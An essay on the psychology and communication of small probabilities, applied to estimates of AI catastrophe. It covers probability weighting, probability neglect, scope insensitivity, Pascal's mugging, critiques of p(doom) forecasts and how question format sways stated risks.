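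If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With δ at 0.69 and a 1% chance, p^δ is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.040, so people treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%. The same calculation turns 10% into 17%, 20% into 26% and 50% into 45%. People overweight the chance of a loss when it is below about 38% and underweight it when it is higher.

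The value of δ comes from an experiment in which 25 graduate students each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of imaginary money. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $200 (an expected loss of $2) was about as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 (an expected loss of $4) was about as bad as losing $14. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 4% figure is an extrapolation. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

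The general pattern has held up well. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a team that put the 1979 paper's 17 questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of them. This supports the idea that people depart from expected value in predictable ways, but it doesn't confirm the exact value of δ.

If people weighed AI catastrophe as these students weighed money, a 1% warning would worry them about four times as much as multiplying the probability by the loss implies. Overweighting therefore makes it more puzzling that listeners are unmoved by such a warning, but it may explain why quoting a higher probability adds less worry than the speaker expects. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the weight by 4.3 instead of 10, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies it by 1.5 instead of 2.

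Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that people care much more about cutting a risk from 1% to nothing than about cutting it from 4% to 3%. The curve predicts this because it is steepest at the ends. By the formula, removing the last percentage point is worth about two and a half times as much. Nobody proposing a law on AI can honestly promise to reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero, whereas an insurer can offer to remove a financial risk completely.

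### Ignoring the risk or paying far too much

The average response to a risk can hide opposite responses among individuals. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) let people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at chances ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%. At 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more. When the researchers raised the possible loss to $40, people split in the same way and stayed split over 50 rounds.

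Suppose half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids eight times the expected loss. The average bid is four times the expected loss, which looks like Tversky and Kahneman's weight for a 1% chance, even though nobody in the group bid that amount. Tversky and Kahneman's own students varied too. Three of the 25 usually preferred to gamble when a loss was unlikely, which is the opposite of what the curve implies.

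The split also appears when more money is at stake. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment in which people faced very small chances of large losses. Many wouldn't pay anything for insurance, while many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the chances vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest paid more. Estimates of AI risk are very vague, so a speaker who admits that nobody knows the probability may lose fewer listeners than he fears. But the people in the experiment had no reason to doubt that there was a risk, and many people who hear about AI catastrophe do doubt it.

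*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One possible explanation it discusses is that people don't protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. Sunstein likewise thinks people sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" when they should ask how likely the harm is.

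People also find it hard to judge a small number on its own. Sunstein cites an experiment in which different groups were willing to pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks, and it probably just looked small. Seeing the risks side by side doesn't fully solve the problem. In another study that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although a reduction three times as large should have been worth about three times as much.

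### Risks people read about and risks they live with

The people in these experiments read the odds, but most people learn how dangerous everyday things are by doing them. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, compared the two ways of learning with 100 students in Israel. Half read descriptions of gambles. The other half clicked two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one to play for real money.

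In one problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned about them by clicking. The students who clicked acted as if the large loss was less likely than it was. Over six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in how often they chose the option with the better average result.

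The students who clicked made a median of only 15 clicks per problem, divided between the two buttons. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time. 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that if people rarely saw the unlikely outcome, they may have responded sensibly to a misleading sample without underweighting anything. Barron and Ursino (2013) recount this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, but they think the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

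For human extinction, it makes little difference who is right, because no living person has experienced it, and that would be true even if the past risk had been high. People's experience of AI may also mislead them. Each harmless conversation with a chatbot is like another click on which nothing bad happens, but if the danger comes only from much more capable systems, these conversations are not samples of that risk.

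### When the outcome is frightening

People in the money experiments responded to the odds, though imperfectly. They may stop responding to the odds when an outcome arouses strong feelings. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that the weight people give a probability depends on how they feel about the outcome, so a 1% chance of something frightening gets more weight than a 1% chance of losing an equivalent sum.

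In a well-known experiment, participants imagined a study that carried some chance of a $20 penalty or, for other participants, of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is close to the expected loss. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half even though the shock was 99 times as likely.

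Sunstein calls this reaction probability neglect. He argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they concentrate on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He grants that large differences in probability often still matter to people, but less than they should. As a legal scholar, he worried mainly that frightened citizens would demand protection from remote dangers, and that agencies that gave in might spend a great deal to achieve very little. He adds that a government trying to raise concern about a genuine danger should describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. The shock experiment didn't test that advice, since everyone in it was given a probability.

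The experimental support for probability neglect is mixed. In another experiment in the same paper, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had a 1% chance of getting their choice, 70% picked the kiss, compared with 35% when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% picking the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any of the paper's experiments. The failure to repeat the kiss result doesn't refute the shock result, because looking forward to a kiss isn't much like dreading pain, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the $7 and $10 figures.

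A different method provides better evidence. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 people what they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a medicine, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between drugs, for example one with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by losing the amount they had said they would pay to avoid it. Someone who weighed only probabilities and money values would choose the same way both times, but on average people switched in 46% of cases.

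A switching rate near 50% could mean that people were guessing, so Pachur and colleagues compared each person's choices with simple decision rules. More people seemed to weigh the size of a loss against its probability when the losses were money, while more seemed to avoid the worse side effect and disregard the probabilities when the losses were side effects. In a later study, the researchers recorded which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

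According to Sunstein, probability neglect depends on whether people can picture the worst case. When they can, as with an electric shock, a 1% chance would frighten them about as much as a 50% chance. This would help anyone warning about a small chance of AI catastrophe, but listeners may not be able to picture one.

People can give a small chance too much weight or none, depending on whether they regard it as a real possibility, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. Tversky and Kahneman required people to respond to a gamble, whereas the people bidding for insurance were free to treat the risk as zero, and some did. Hertwig and colleagues left half their students to discover the rare outcome for themselves, and many never did. When people see the outcome as a real possibility and are also frightened by it, its exact probability may not matter much.

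### How many lives are at stake

People are also insensitive to the size of the loss, the other factor in the multiplication. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the students' feelings about losses grew more slowly than the losses, with a median exponent of 0.88. At that exponent, a loss 100 times as large would feel only about 58 times as bad (100^0.88). The study used sums of a few hundred dollars, and nobody knows whether the same exponent applies to deaths.

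Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish between valuing something by calculation and valuing it by feeling. When people calculate, the value they assign rises steadily with quantity, but when they go by feeling, it depends mostly on whether the thing is present and much less on how much of it there is. In one experiment, people who saw dots representing endangered pandas offered about twice as much money to save four as to save one, while those who saw photographs offered about the same for either number.

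People also judge a number of lives saved relative to the total at risk. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When it killed 290,000 a year, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many lives for the same grant.

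A warning that AI could kill 8 billion people may therefore get little more response than one that it could kill 80 million. The expected-loss argument depends on the listener feeling the difference, or at least agreeing to calculate it.

Extinction might be an exception, because it would also end humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because survivors could rebuild. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave 2,507 people, drawn from the British and US public and from British students, a version of this comparison in which the smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people.

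In a study by Schubert and colleagues, participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. But when asked to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone, most saw a larger difference between the first two. Only a minority agreed with Parfit that the difference between the last two is larger. More people agreed with him when the victims were zebras, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when they were prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Most people did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a future much better than the present. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually concentrate on the death and suffering of those alive at the time.

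Most listeners don't spontaneously care about trillions of future lives, and they aren't necessarily mistaken, since philosophers disagree about how much the lives of people who don't yet exist should count. A speaker can leave those lives out, because the expected-loss argument works without them.

### Reactions to 1%, 10% and 50%

Applied to a warning about AI, the findings predict different reactions to the same number:

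| | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying chance by loss | Weight of 1% | Weight of 10% | Weight of 50% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve | About 4% | About 17% | About 45% |
| Split response to unlikely hazards | Some ignore it, others overreact | Roughly in proportion | Roughly in proportion |
| Learning from experience | Too little weight | Too little weight | No clear prediction, since the finding concerns rare events |
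| Probability neglect, if the listener pictures the outcome vividly | Strong alarm | About the same alarm | About the same alarm |

Insensitivity to scale would make every entry depend less on how many people might die. It doesn't favour one probability over another.

Applying these findings to AI catastrophe is an extrapolation, since only Schubert and colleagues asked about extinction. Tversky and Kahneman expected their pattern for unlikely losses to hold only when the outcomes were not extreme. In most of the experiments, the experimenter also guaranteed the odds. A listener who hears a stranger put the chance of catastrophe at 50% may not believe him, in which case her reaction doesn't show how she weighs a 50% chance.

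The predictions differ most at 1%. Some people told that the risk is 1% could dismiss it while others become badly frightened, and a survey that reported only their average concern would not show this split. The insurance experiments give less reason to expect anyone to treat a 10% risk as zero.

### Whether ignoring a tiny chance is a mistake

It is debatable whether people are making a mistake when they depart from expected value for very small probabilities, although the discussion so far has treated expected value as the correct standard.

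In *Pascal's Mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells a story based on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to come back with far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer, eventually claiming magical powers. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The mugger can offer a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life, which makes the expected gain a thousand days, so Pascal has to hand over his wallet if he maximises expected value.

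Almost everyone thinks Pascal should keep his money. One response is that he should become more doubtful as the mugger's promises grow. That may be right, but the mugger can promise any amount, so Pascal's doubts would have to grow at least as fast as the promises.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that the rule of maximizing expected utility is itself at fault, and that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise they could needlessly end up poor and close to death from chasing enormous prizes they never win. The average payoff is a good guide for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, but nobody lives long enough to make enough one-in-a-quadrillion bets for the results to average out.

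Any rule for ignoring very small chances needs a cutoff. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But whether a danger falls below the cutoff depends on how finely someone divides it. A 1% chance of catastrophe could be made up of a thousand separate scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Someone who applied Buffon's cutoff to each scenario would ignore all of them, and therefore the whole 1%.

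Groups have less excuse than individuals for ignoring small chances. Sunstein thinks one person can sensibly disregard a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator can't when 200 million people face it, because the expected toll is 400 deaths. An individual can't count on outcomes averaging out, but a population can if each person faces the risk separately. Extinction risk doesn't average out this way, because everyone would die together or nobody would.

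Beckstead and Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every way of judging such gambles has implications that are hard to accept. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems a good deal. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten, leaves her with 99.9% of her previous chance, and looks just as good. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once.

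If she accepts every exchange, Beckstead and Thomas call her reckless, because she has given up a sure good for a practically non-existent chance of a greater one. If she stops somewhere, they call her timid, because she has refused a vast improvement to avoid a tiny increase in risk. She could instead say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. She would then have to reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three features.

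Monton's rule is timid and has the drawbacks of timid rules. But multiplying chance by loss is reckless, so someone who ignores a one-in-a-quadrillion chance isn't making an elementary error that a lesson in expected value would correct.

### When the chance isn't tiny

Most people who worry about AI don't claim the probability of catastrophe is tiny, so they don't need Pascal's wager. Even the median AI expert in the forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about the same as the chance of rolling a double six. Someone who refuses the mugger's offer on Monton's grounds would still refuse to play a game in which a double six killed everyone.

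Even the sceptics' median estimate in the collaboration, 0.12%, was twelve times Buffon's cutoff. Someone who shares their view and thinks nothing should be done has to argue that action would be useless or too expensive, not just that the risk is small.

A better way to arrive at tiny probabilities is to look at how much a particular action would change the risk. With Jones's cautious figures, a 1% increase in spending lowers a 1% risk of extinction to 0.9999%, a reduction of one in a million. One person's donation would lower it by far less. A listener who accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe can still feel that the appeal for her money resembles the mugger's.

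Whether a rule like Monton's covers this case depends on which probability it discounts. If it applies to the probability of extinction, she should count the small change she makes, because that probability stays well above any plausible cutoff whether or not she donates. But if the rule applies to the chance that her own donation makes the difference, she may ignore that chance. Everyone else might then do the same, including people who together could have reduced the risk a great deal. Many people vote in large elections, which raise the same difficulty.

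Suppose, though, that the speaker means 10% but the listener considers the probability negligible, perhaps because she took "a chance of extinction" as a figure of speech or because she thinks the true figure is far lower. If the speaker responds by dwelling on how much would be lost, or adds the trillions of people who might live later, he sounds more like Pascal's mugger. Raising the stakes gives her no reason to revise her estimate of the probability, and it may make her more suspicious. The speaker would do better to argue about the probability itself, by explaining what would have to happen for things to go wrong and why he doesn't think it far-fetched.

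People may decline to investigate a small chance of a very large loss, and that can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, try to explain why people often don't insure against rare, large losses even at favourable prices. They assume that people maximise expected utility but need time or effort to find out how likely a rare event is. If people expect the effort to outweigh the benefit, they don't look into the risk and don't buy insurance. Investigating AI risk takes a lot of time. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the question, and the sceptics' median estimate hardly moved. Someone with a job and a family who doubts she can affect the outcome has little reason to spend that long on it.

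## What listeners take a stated probability to mean

Someone who won't spend weeks investigating AI risk has little to go on except the number, and people interpret it differently. A speaker who puts the chance of doom at 10% is reporting how strongly he believes it will happen, but a listener may take the number for a measurement.

### Counts, models and beliefs

An insurer's figure for the chance of a car accident is a frequency, because it comes from counting past accidents. An estimate of the risk from asteroids comes largely from a model. Nobody has directly observed an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have observed.

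A p(doom) of 10% is a credence, a judgement the speaker has formed by reading arguments and following the technology, perhaps also drawing on how often loosely similar things happen, such as animal species dying out.

All three kinds of probability can be stated as "10%", so listeners can easily confuse them. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal and numerical estimates, numbers give the impression that somebody has measured and calculated. The psychologists Budescu and Wallsten therefore proposed that an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows. A speaker who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible. So one listener may wrongly assume there is a study behind a bare "10%", while another may realise there can't be one and conclude that the speaker made the number up.

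People who write information for patients can avoid this kind of confusion by saying which group a percentage describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which doesn't specify who the 10% are a share of. This doesn't work for extinction, because there is no group of cases to name. A listener who hears "a 10% chance of extinction" might think that 10% of people will die, or that 10% of experts expect a catastrophe. A speaker could avoid this by saying that he thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

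### Which doom, by when, and under what conditions

The event being predicted is also unclear. "Doom" covers both extinction and loss of control, and speakers often give no date. Some people mean the next ten years, others mean this century, and the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time. Some include nuclear war or climate change. Speakers seldom say whether they assume that someone builds very advanced AI, or that governments do nothing about it.

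Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI more capable than people by 2100. If so, she expects a catastrophe by then with a probability of 25% if governments don't regulate it and 10% if they do, and she thinks regulation is as likely as not. She also thinks half of the possible catastrophes would leave survivors. She could honestly give any of these figures as her p(doom):

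| What she takes the question to mean | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if such AI exists and governments don't regulate it | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if governments don't regulate it | 20% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, taking everything into account | 14% |
| Extinction by 2100, taking everything into account | 7% |

Two people who agree completely could spend an evening arguing about whether the answer is 25% or 7%.

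Some people who take the risk seriously want to drop the term p(doom), partly because they think it persuades nobody. They argue that most people find explicit probabilities odd, and are likely to reject both the number and the claim if the claim also seems odd. In their view, campaigners convinced the world that climate change and nuclear war were dangerous without asking the public to think in Bayesian terms. They also say p(doom) has become so associated with one subculture that outsiders can easily mock it. They would rather speakers name the outcome they fear, and tell a general audience something like "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". They admit that their argument is speculation based on a lot of arguing online.

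One objection to avoiding numbers is that vague language only postpones the problem. If a speaker says that AI is risky, somebody will answer that every technology is risky and people are still alive, and it is hard to respond without discussing how likely the harm is. Another objection is that outsiders will mock the belief that AI may kill everyone, whatever term its holders use. A third is that many people used to dismiss appeals to protect the distant future as mathematical blackmail, since even a minuscule probability seemed to justify unlimited spending. It helped to tell them that the probability wasn't minuscule. But speakers who believe a catastrophe is likely can say so without giving a number.

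The critics seem right about the abbreviation, which saves a few words but makes the meaning much less clear. Their advice to avoid numbers altogether is harder to assess, because the alternatives also have problems.

Leaving out the conditions can also make the risk sound fixed. A listener who hears "10%" may not realise that the figure depends on what people do. The researcher above thinks regulation would cut the risk by more than half, which would give listeners a reason to support it, but they can't learn this from "my p(doom) is 14%".

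### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticize the numbers more thoroughly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They begin by arguing that individuals may act on any hunch, but a government that restricts what people do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must justify the restriction to those who lose by it. A probability alone isn't enough to justify it. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

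Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster could provide the justification. One way is to use past cases, but the candidates (extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution, accidents that killed many people) are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to use a theory, as asteroid forecasters do, but AI risk depends on technical progress and government, and nobody has reliable equations for those. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

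Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good track record is not enough reason to trust an unexplained probability of AI catastrophe. Someone who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting AI catastrophe, and an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. This is because the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly.

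This result depends on a record made up mostly of ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really had a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none would happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Researchers can therefore ask people about many rare events to test whether they exaggerate small risks. But accurate estimates for lightning strikes don't show that someone will estimate AI risk accurately, so the objection still holds for AI.

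Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under one common rule, a forecaster who calls something impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone with a wide range in mind has reason to report a figure towards the top of it.

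The last point is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a note, such a rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of the range. Someone who can't decide between 0.01% and 10%, and gives them equal weight, should report about 5%. This is also the figure to use in the expected-loss argument, though it may look inflated.

They conclude that governments should ignore these estimates, refuse to restrict AI development, and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

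The main reply is that a government can't avoid having an estimate. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, makes this argument in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says officials who debate AI risk already assume some probability, and if they don't state it, nobody can tell where they disagree. Suppose a law would do as much harm as the loss of a million lives but would halve the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The law is worth passing if that chance is above 0.025%, because half of 0.025% of 8 billion is a million. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the law because it would do more harm than good is acting as if the chance is lower.

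Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they are proposing a burden of proof, under which people stay free until someone justifies restricting them. This position is coherent but not neutral about the risk. One reader of their essay asked whether, given the uncertainty, governments should also check that their policies would be good if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about AI catastrophe.

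*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts about AI progress make people accountable, because others can check who tends to be right. Others can check forecasts about tests and products that will appear in the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour making, but they can't directly check forecasts of extinction in this way.

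Karger concedes part of their case. He thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms. So the two sides mostly agree that an unexplained 10% is a poor basis for a law, but they disagree about whether to improve the estimate or leave it out.

Decision-makers can misread even a sound estimate. Lina Khan, when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and gave a p(doom) of about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, so both might as well skip the numbers.

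### Words, percentages and "1 in X"

People attach different numbers to the same probability words. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) recounts a survey in which 23 intelligence officers gave different numbers to phrases common in intelligence reports. German accountants assigned lower probabilities than American accountants to the probability phrases in international accounting standards. The UN's climate panel tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. Budescu and colleagues found that readers still tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

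Words can also make small risks seem bigger. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who were told only in words how common side effects were gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who also saw numbers. The difference was greatest for rare side effects. A speaker who says "a small chance" instead of "1%" may therefore alarm listeners more, but partly because they will think he means more than 1%.

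The format of a probability also affects how large people think it is. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* compared four ways of writing the same probability. People rated the risk 11 points higher when it appeared as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1000", and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The gap may shrink for very small risks. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 534 people judged an increase in immigration. Of those who saw it as a percentage, 54.1% called it high or very high, compared with 76.5% of those who saw the same increase as "1 in X".

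A format can make a risk feel bigger without making it clearer. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) mentions a study in which people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests giving a number in more than one format and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. A speaker could follow the first suggestion by saying "a 10% chance, or 1 in 10."

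### A year or a lifetime

A risk also looks different depending on the period it covers. If a town has a 0.2% chance of a flood each year, its chance of avoiding one for 75 years is 0.998 to the power of 75, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of at least one flood. Many people would ignore 0.2% and take 14% seriously, though both figures describe the same risk.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found in 1978 that people told the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident were more willing to wear seat belts than people told the risk per trip. The chance of dying on any one trip is so small that buckling up hardly seems worth the trouble, but a lifetime of driving includes tens of thousands of trips. Later research found a similar effect when people were told the risk of a flood over decades instead of a single year.

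Someone warning about AI could choose a long period to get a larger probability, and a sceptic could choose a short one to get a smaller probability. A 10% chance of catastrophe over 75 years equals a constant risk of about 0.14% a year, or 1 in 700. But hardly anyone thinks AI risk is constant. People who expect a catastrophe usually expect it around the time AI becomes much more capable than people, so an annual average would understate the danger in those years and overstate it now.

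A credence may not accumulate over time as a flood risk does. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI inevitably kills its makers and a 90% chance that it is harmless. His p(doom) is 10% whether the period is fifty years or a thousand. A listener who treats that figure as a frequency, and assumes the risk returns every generation, will be far more worried than the speaker.

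### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers could give a range to make it obvious that they are guessing, but they may fear that listeners will trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust.

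In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. For unemployment, everyone read that an official report estimated the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. Some read only this estimate, others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest also read that there was "some uncertainty" and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance. The range didn't reduce trust in the report's writers, while the verbal statement reduced it slightly.

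*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that people trusted information less when it came with a verbal statement of uncertainty and no range than when it came with a numerical range, though the effect on trust in the source was inconsistent. The verbal statement may reduce trust more because it leaves readers to imagine how wrong the number could be.

These results favour "between 2% and 30%" over "10%, but nobody really knows", but they may not carry over to AI. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas the top of a 2–30% range is fifteen times the bottom. In their second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues varied the width only from half to twice the original range. They also studied facts about the present, which someone could in principle check, and note that people intuitively distinguish this kind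 of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future.

Confidence can be persuasive too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people often treat high probabilities as a sign of expertise, but that stating them backfires when listeners can see how accurate the speaker was. Listeners can't check a forecast about extinction in 2100 until then, so a speaker who gives an honest range is at some disadvantage against an opponent who is certain that extinction will or won't happen.

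### From 2% to one in 30 million

The tournament's organisers found that question format had a much larger effect. They surveyed 912 college graduates from outside the tournament, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These estimates were close to those of the experts and superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

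The organisers then went back to members of the same sample and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including tossing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

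The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. For a population of 8 billion, that lowers the expected loss from 160 million lives to about 270.

This is compatible with the finding that "1 in X" makes risks feel bigger. Those experiments gave people a number and asked how it felt, while the organisers asked people to produce one. If 1 in 1,000 feels like a lot, someone who wants to express "very unlikely" has to choose a larger X. The same person might write "1%" on a percentage scale and feel she had said much the same thing.

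The examples probably mattered too, but the organisers changed them at the same time as the format. In a follow-up they removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left. They may have meant that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, without having a figure in mind. Asking for a percentage can push answers up by suggesting a number between 1 and 99. Asking people to give percentages after seeing the same rare events, or to fill in X after seeing only common ones, would help separate the effect of the examples from that of the format.

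Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wondered whether the experts' estimates would fall as far in the second format. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought that specialists with settled views and superforecasters used to handling probabilities would be less affected. That is plausible, but, as one reader replied, an effect far smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still matter a great deal. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the organisers hadn't tried the second format on either group.

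Most of the people asked probably had no precise belief beforehand, so neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a good estimate of what the public believes.

### What a shift of a few points means

A message that raises the average estimate by two or three points may still have had an effect, even though format alone can move an answer this far. Researchers who ask the same question before and after a message, or put the same question to everyone in a randomised experiment, keep the format constant. Format therefore can't by itself explain the change, though it does affect how large the change looks.

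Suppose someone hears an argument that she treats as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. If she started at 2%, she should move to 3.9% under Bayes' rule, a rise of about two percentage points. If the other format had led her to start at 1 in 30 million, she should move to 1 in 15 million, and a survey that measures percentage points would record no change. Her estimate roughly doubles in both cases, so the ratio between her answers is a better guide than the difference to how much the argument affected her, provided her answers reflect real probabilities. If she only meant "unlikely" the first time and "a bit less unlikely" the second, neither measure is very informative.

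Response scales also distort answers, as the buttons in AI Impacts' poll did. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, researchers told people about side effects with chances of 0.1% and 0.01%, but the answer scale accepted only whole percentages. Anyone who believed what they had read had to answer 0% or 1%. Many AI sceptics would have the same difficulty. Kestin and Soares calculated their average rise from the midpoints of the ranges people chose, so a move from 59% to 61% counted as a rise of 20 points.

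How much closer two groups seem to have come can depend on whether the gap between them is measured in points or as a ratio. Karger says that during the tournament the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure went only from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. The superforecasters had also moved away from the experts.

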